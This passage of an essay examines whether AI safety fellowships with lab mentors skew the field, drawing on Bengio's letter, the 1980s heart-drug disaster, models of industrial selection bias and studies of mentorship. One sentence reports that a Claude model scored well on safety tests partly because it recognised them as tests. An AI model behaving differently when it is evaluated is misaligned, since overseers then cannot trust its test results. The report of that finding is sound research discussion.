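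Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning (the approach behind today's AI), thinks lab employees can't change enough from the inside. On 8 October, Bengio (2026) told them in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* that safety efforts were not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicted with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He acknowledged real reasons to stay, especially access to information and resources. But he said motivated reasoning had once led him to play down the dangers of AI so that he could continue the research he loved.

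That warning applies to a lab mentor who gives career advice, since the mentor has already made the choice the fellow is considering. It also applies to Bengio, whose letter was partly a recruitment appeal. He founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, and he wrote that LawZero and groups like it lacked time and people. He may still be right, but fellows should allow for his interest in hiring as they would for a mentor's interest in filling a team.

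The evidence on how much insiders can do is mixed. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools that could deliberately slow automated AI development. The letter got attention because its signers worked at the companies. If everyone who agreed with Bengio resigned, fewer insiders would sign the next one. But Benton and Coxon could speak more freely after they left. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers doesn't help settle the question, because the reasons are disputed.

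Some people have taken lab jobs well aware of the objections. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes leaving MATS's largest donor, where he had investigated the risks of advanced AI during more than six years on staff, to help design Claude's character. He probably didn't need a fellowship or a lab mentor to persuade him that Anthropic was a reasonable place to work. Many experienced people in AI safety share this view, and fellows could pick it up from them.

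Bengio was writing to people who already had lab jobs. Fellows have no equity or inside knowledge to lose, so they give up less by turning down a lab than employees do by leaving one. But they also have less to offer a place like METR or LawZero, and MATS's interviews suggest that many organisations lack the senior staff to train beginners. If many fellows avoided labs next year, some might not find a job in the field. Experienced people who leave labs could help by supervising newcomers at their new organisations, as Benton could at METR.

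## Mentors and industry funding in other sciences

Medical researchers took company money, and used it to train students, long before AI safety fellowships existed. In at least one case, company funding helped change a whole field's methods and contributed to a great many deaths, even though the researchers seem to have sincerely believed in their work.

### The heart-drug disaster

An irregular heartbeat, or arrhythmia, sets off most heart attacks, so many doctors in the 1980s expected drugs that suppressed arrhythmias to save lives. In 1989, a large randomised trial reported that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By then doctors had prescribed them widely, and they may have killed tens or even hundreds of thousands of people. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, trace how the field came to accept these drugs.

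The Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown had proposed the idea cautiously in 1979, warning that the drugs could sometimes make arrhythmias worse. His group treated only high-risk patients and tested drugs by counting deaths. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic and tested drugs by checking whether they suppressed arrhythmias. That took days or weeks, while counting deaths took years and cost far more.

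Drug companies preferred to work with Morganroth and Winkle. They organised a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should evaluate the drugs and had Morganroth chair it. One speaker called measuring cardiac deaths "unreasonably expensive". Researchers with other views attended, but none gave a talk on how to measure whether the drugs worked. Winkle later found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously. The companies then cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his funding, published many papers, and later wrote textbooks and sat on FDA panels. Eventually even researchers without company money were using his measure.

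Morganroth used the same methods before and after he worked with industry, and many industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. Holman and Bruner conclude that companies found researchers whose methods already suited industry and helped them do more of the same work, without needing to change anyone's mind.

### A model in which everyone is honest

Holman and Bruner simulated a community of 20 scientists choosing between two treatments to check that selection alone could have this effect. In the heart case, the choice is between leaving the patient alone, which works 50% of the time, and giving the drug, which works 45% of the time. Each scientist uses whichever treatment they currently think is better, shares the results with colleagues, and applies Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. Funding never affects a scientist's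 beliefs directly.

But the scientists use different methods, and two who give the same drug may disagree about what counts as a success. Each scientist therefore has their own apparent success rate for each treatment, drawn from a bell curve around the true rate. A wider curve means the community's methods vary more. A scientist who counts steady heartbeats as successes might see the drug work 52% of the time.

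The company funds scientist *i* if

*p*ᵢ(B) > *p*(B) + *T*

where *p*ᵢ(B) is the drug's success rate by that scientist's method, *p*(B) is its true rate, and *T* is how flattering the method has to be. With *T* at 0.03, a scientist gets money if their method shows the drug working more than 48% of the time. Scientists start out running between 50 and 100 trials a round, and company money pays for *F* more.

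In each round there is a 2% chance that one scientist leaves. The replacement arrives with random beliefs but learns a method from someone already in the community. The chance of learning it from scientist *k* is

*E*ₖ / (sum of everyone's *E*)

where *E* is the number of trials a scientist runs per round. Company money therefore does two things: it produces more evidence from flattering methods, and it makes newcomers more likely to learn them.

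Even without a company, communities with more varied methods were less likely to settle on the better treatment, because more of their scientists used methods that favoured the drug. Company funding lowered the odds further, and more funding lowered them more. If all the scientists used the same methods, the company had nobody to favour, so its funding did no harm.

Suppose ten heart researchers each treat 60 patients a year. Five judge drugs by their effect on heartbeats and five by their effect on deaths. A company then pays for each researcher in the heartbeat group to treat another 60 patients a year. If a newcomer's chance of choosing a mentor is proportional to the number of patients that mentor treats, the chance that the next newcomer learns the heartbeat method rises from 50% to 67% (600 of 900 patients). If researchers leave at random and a newcomer replaces each one, the heartbeat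 group grows from five to eight after about 23 departures.

Now suppose a public agency has five grants, each paying for 60 more patients.

| Funding (invented figures) | Patients per heartbeat researcher | Patients per deaths researcher | Chance that a newcomer learns the heartbeat method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| Company only | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| Company, plus public grants to the five who treat the most patients | 180 | 60 | 75% |
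| Company, plus public grants that ignore company-funded patients | 150 on average | 90 on average | 62.5% |

In the last row, the agency ignores the company's patients, so all ten researchers look equally productive and the agency draws lots. Although the public agency has no bias of its own, it makes the problem worse when it rewards output, because the company has already paid for some of that output. Holman and Bruner found the same pattern in their simulations, where independent grants to the most productive scientists made the community less reliable and grants that disregarded company-funded trials made it considerably more reliable.

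### Does the company need to know whom to pick?

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that the company in this model knows exactly how much each scientist's method favors the drug, which no real company could know in advance. They built a version with 100 scientists in which the company learns by trial and error, funding scientists and noting which ones produce favorable results.

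They expected this to weaken the effect, but the company could still disrupt agreement on the truth, and did so more easily when methods were more varied. Scientists in this version keep the same method throughout, so a company can shift a community's beliefs even without influencing how newcomers are trained. The company does have to fund scientists at random sometimes, or it commits too early to people who happened to please it at first.

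Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto also doubt that a public agency could reliably identify company-funded work, since researchers often disclose their funding poorly. They suggest awarding some funding by lottery among proposals that pass a quality check. In their simulations, a funder that chose recipients at random made it harder for the company to mislead the community.

Reviews of real clinical trials are consistent with the selection explanation. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto cite several which found that company-sponsored studies favour the sponsor more often, though the sponsored studies' methods score at least as well on standard quality checks. This pattern could also arise if companies compare their drugs with poor alternatives or leave bad results unpublished, and quality checks can miss both.

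### How far the model fits AI safety fellowships

Holman and Bruner's model applies when researchers use varied methods, merit is rewarded, and a company can choose whom to support. AI safety meets all three conditions. Labs hire researchers whose work suits the company and give them computing power, colleagues and AI models to study, which help them produce papers. MATS then chooses mentors largely by their average ratings from advisors, who presumably give weight to those papers.

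Philanthropists pay for nearly all of MATS, but this may not offset the labs' influence. When MATS assigns fellows to a lab mentor with an excellent record, it acts much like the public agency in the third row of the table, because the lab helped build that record. MATS accepts some lower-rated mentors for variety, which should help. Judging applicants partly by what they achieved with the resources they had would also help.

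Fellowships can also give a company the information about researchers that Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto thought it would lack. Anthropic works with its fellows for months before hiring over a third of them, so it can learn who suits it without guessing from applications.

A newcomer in the model, however, copies one method and keeps it for a whole career, while a fellow may spend only 12 weeks with a mentor. In the invented example, suppose newcomers copy their mentor's method half the time and otherwise pick one of the two methods at random. With company funding alone, the heartbeat group would level off at around 64% of the community. If newcomers always copied their mentors, it would tend to take over completely. Weak transmission could therefore shift a field a long way toward one method without making everyone use it, as long as new people keep bringing their own ideas.

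Freedom to publish is less of a safeguard than it seems. Morganroth could publish as much as he liked, and the method spread through his papers. A fellowship that encourages fellows to publish protects them against secrecy, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will publish on questions the company didn't fund.

The biggest difference is that a drug company makes money if people believe its drug works, while Anthropic gains little from wrongly believing that debate helps weak judges, because it needs supervision methods that work. A lab does have a commercial interest in some answers, such as whether a new AI system is safe enough to release. Otherwise, lab influence probably affects which questions researchers ask more than which answers they reach. The model doesn't cover the choice of questions, since all its scientists study the same one.

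The heart drugs are a closer match for the problem of convenient measurements. Arrhythmia suppression was a quick substitute for measuring survival, as a safety test score is for measuring good behaviour in the world. Anthropic's own researchers helped show that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well on such tests partly because it recognised them as tests, much as industry-funded cardiologists helped run the trial that discredited the drugs. Anthropic's researchers showed this before the model's release, whereas the cardiologists' results came after doctors had prescribed the drugs for years.

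### Students who leave their mentor's topics

University mentors can also train researchers much like themselves, so company funding is only part of the question. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, followed 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, maths and physics, who published more than 1.1 million papers between 1960 and 2017. They used PhD theses and online academic family trees to find out who had supervised whom.

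Strong students seek out strong mentors, so a mentor's successful students might have succeeded anyway. To reduce this problem, Ma and colleagues grouped mentors who were alike in 11 respects, including field, citations, number of students and university rank. One mentor in each group later won a scientific prize. The researchers counted only the prizewinners' students who had graduated before the prize, and in a stricter test at least ten years before it, so these students could hardly have chosen their mentor because of the prize. The prizewinners' students and the other mentors' students also got first jobs at similarly ranked universities, which suggests that employers thought they were about equally promising.

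After adjusting for other differences, Ma and colleagues estimated that students of future prizewinners were 2.1 times as likely as other students to win a prize themselves. For about ten years after graduating, they published fewer papers than the other students and had fewer citations (28 a year compared with 37), but they later overtook them.

Ma and colleagues also measured how much each student's topics differed from the mentor's. Students whose topics differed more were more likely to win prizes and to be members of the US National Academy of Sciences. Students who wrote a larger share of their papers with their mentor were less likely to achieve either. Ma and colleagues suggest that the best mentors pass on skills that are hard to write down, such as how to choose a problem and frame a question. They also suggest that students can apply these skills, which this report calls research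 taste, to new topics without adopting the mentor's agenda.

This is encouraging for fellows who want to learn from a lab mentor and then go their own way, but the evidence about topics is weaker than the evidence about prizewinning mentors, because the matching made the mentors comparable but not the students who did and didn't change topics. More original students may both leave their mentor's topics and win prizes, and a scientist who is already successful can more easily risk trying something new. Someone who leaves research soon after a PhD may also have published only with their mentor, which would link joint papers to low achievement even if independence had no benefit. Ma and colleagues adjusted for each student's citations and number of co-authors, but that may not remove these problems.

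*Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) found that life scientists whose publications were more similar to their mentors' were more likely to stay in academia and train others. This is compatible with the finding about major prizes, because keeping a research job and winning a prize are different kinds of success. New researchers may do best to stay close to their mentor's work until they have a secure job and then branch out, though neither study tested that strategy.

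Mentors may also prefer students who resemble them. Ma and colleagues cite Blackburn, Chapman and Cameron (1981), who asked 62 highly productive mentors to name their most successful students and found that they overwhelmingly chose people with careers "essentially identical to their own". If AI safety mentors judge in the same way, employers who rely on their references will hear mainly about fellows whose work stayed close to their mentors' own.

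Most of the PhD students in this research probably depended on universities and public grants rather than a company with a product to sell, and they were usually free to publish. The results therefore can't show what a lab employer adds to a mentor's influence, or whether a 12-week fellowship is long enough to pass on skills that PhD students normally absorb over several years. They do give a reason to be patient when judging fellowships. The future prizewinners' students pulled ahead only at the ten-year point, and comparing mentors by their students' early publications would have favored the wrong ones. MATS began in late 2021, so none of its fellows has reached that point.

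### Students and postdocs with industry support

*University-industry relationships in the life sciences* (Gluck, Blumenthal and Stoto, 1987) examined how company money affected trainees, using a 1985 survey of 693 graduate students and postdoctoral fellows at six American universities. *Student-Faculty Ties Examined* (Powledge) reports that 20% received industry support directly and another 15% received it by working with industry-supported faculty. Most of the trainees thought the benefits of increased industry funding outweighed the risks.

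The main risk was secrecy. *Managing the Triple Helix in the Life Sciences*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that 34% of trainees whose advisers had industry support felt constrained in discussing their results with other scientists. Powledge puts the figure at 12% or more of everyone surveyed. The two figures are consistent if the 34% refers to all trainees with industry support, since 34% of the 35% with such support is about 12% of everyone surveyed, or roughly 80 people.

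Trainees with industry-supported advisers also had fewer publications than those without industry support. This doesn't prove that the funding caused the difference, because companies may have supported slower or more applied projects, or trainees who had published less to begin with. But whatever the cause, having fewer papers can make it harder to get a first research job.

Faculty showed the opposite pattern. Blumenthal, Gluck and colleagues surveyed more than 1,200 faculty members for *University-industry research relationships in biotechnology* and found that those with industry support published more than their colleagues. In a later survey, from 1995, faculty with industry funding had published 14.6 papers in three years, compared with 10.1 for those without it. Companies may choose professors who are already productive, as they do in Holman and Bruner's model. Still, the contrast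 between faculty and students suggests that an arrangement shouldn't be judged by how well the mentors are doing. A professor with ten projects can keep one secret and still publish the others, but a student may have only one project and so nothing else to publish.

UC Davis' *Do Funding Sources Shape Research, Stifle Communication?* reports that in the 1995 survey, life scientists with industry relationships were twice as likely as others to say they had considered commercial factors when choosing what to study. If those professors offered projects to their students, commercial priorities could have reached students who never dealt with a company. Industry relationships may have influenced the professors' choice of topics, but professors who already liked applied work probably also found it easier to get industry money.

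Biotechnology companies often had a reason to keep a student's results secret, because they might want to patent them. According to Issues in Science and Technology, sponsors commonly asked for 30 to 90 days to review results before submission for publication, and geneticists with industry funding were more likely to delay publication by over six months. By contrast, AI safety fellows and their programmes usually want a paper within months. Most fellows work with public tools, so the duty of secrecy falls mainly on their mentors.

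Who pays matters too. A MATS fellow with a lab mentor is somewhat like the 15% who had industry-supported advisers, except that philanthropy pays for the fellow and most of the project. An Anthropic fellow is more like the 20% with direct industry support. Asking fellows in both programmes, and fellows with mentors outside the labs, the 1985 question about feeling constrained would help to show whether the mentor's employer or the source of the stipend matters more.

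Later studies have looked at trainees, but the evidence remains thin. Behrens and Gray (2001), in *Unintended consequences of cooperative research*, studied industry sponsorship and graduate students' academic freedom. Chiang (2011), in *A typology of research training in university–industry collaboration*, studied doctoral students in the life sciences in Finland. Issues in Science and Technology found little evidence for or against the idea that industry ties harm trainees, and Thune (2009), in *Doctoral students on the university–industry interface*, noted that relatively little was known even as more doctoral students worked with companies.

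Industrial doctorates now give companies a more formal role. *Industrial doctorates* (2026), a review of research on these programmes, reports that a company usually employs the student, who splits their time equally between the company and a university. Company experts may sit on supervisory committees and help define research topics. This arrangement resembles Anthropic's fellowship, but doctoral students also spend years at a university among people with no stake in the company.

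A lab fellowship could offer some of the same protection by giving each fellow a second mentor from outside the company, ideally one who disagrees with the first about what matters. Liénard and colleagues found that trainees were more likely to continue in research when their mentors' publications were less similar. This is only a correlation, and it comes from training much longer than a fellowship, but adding a second mentor would take a programme perhaps an hour a week per fellow.
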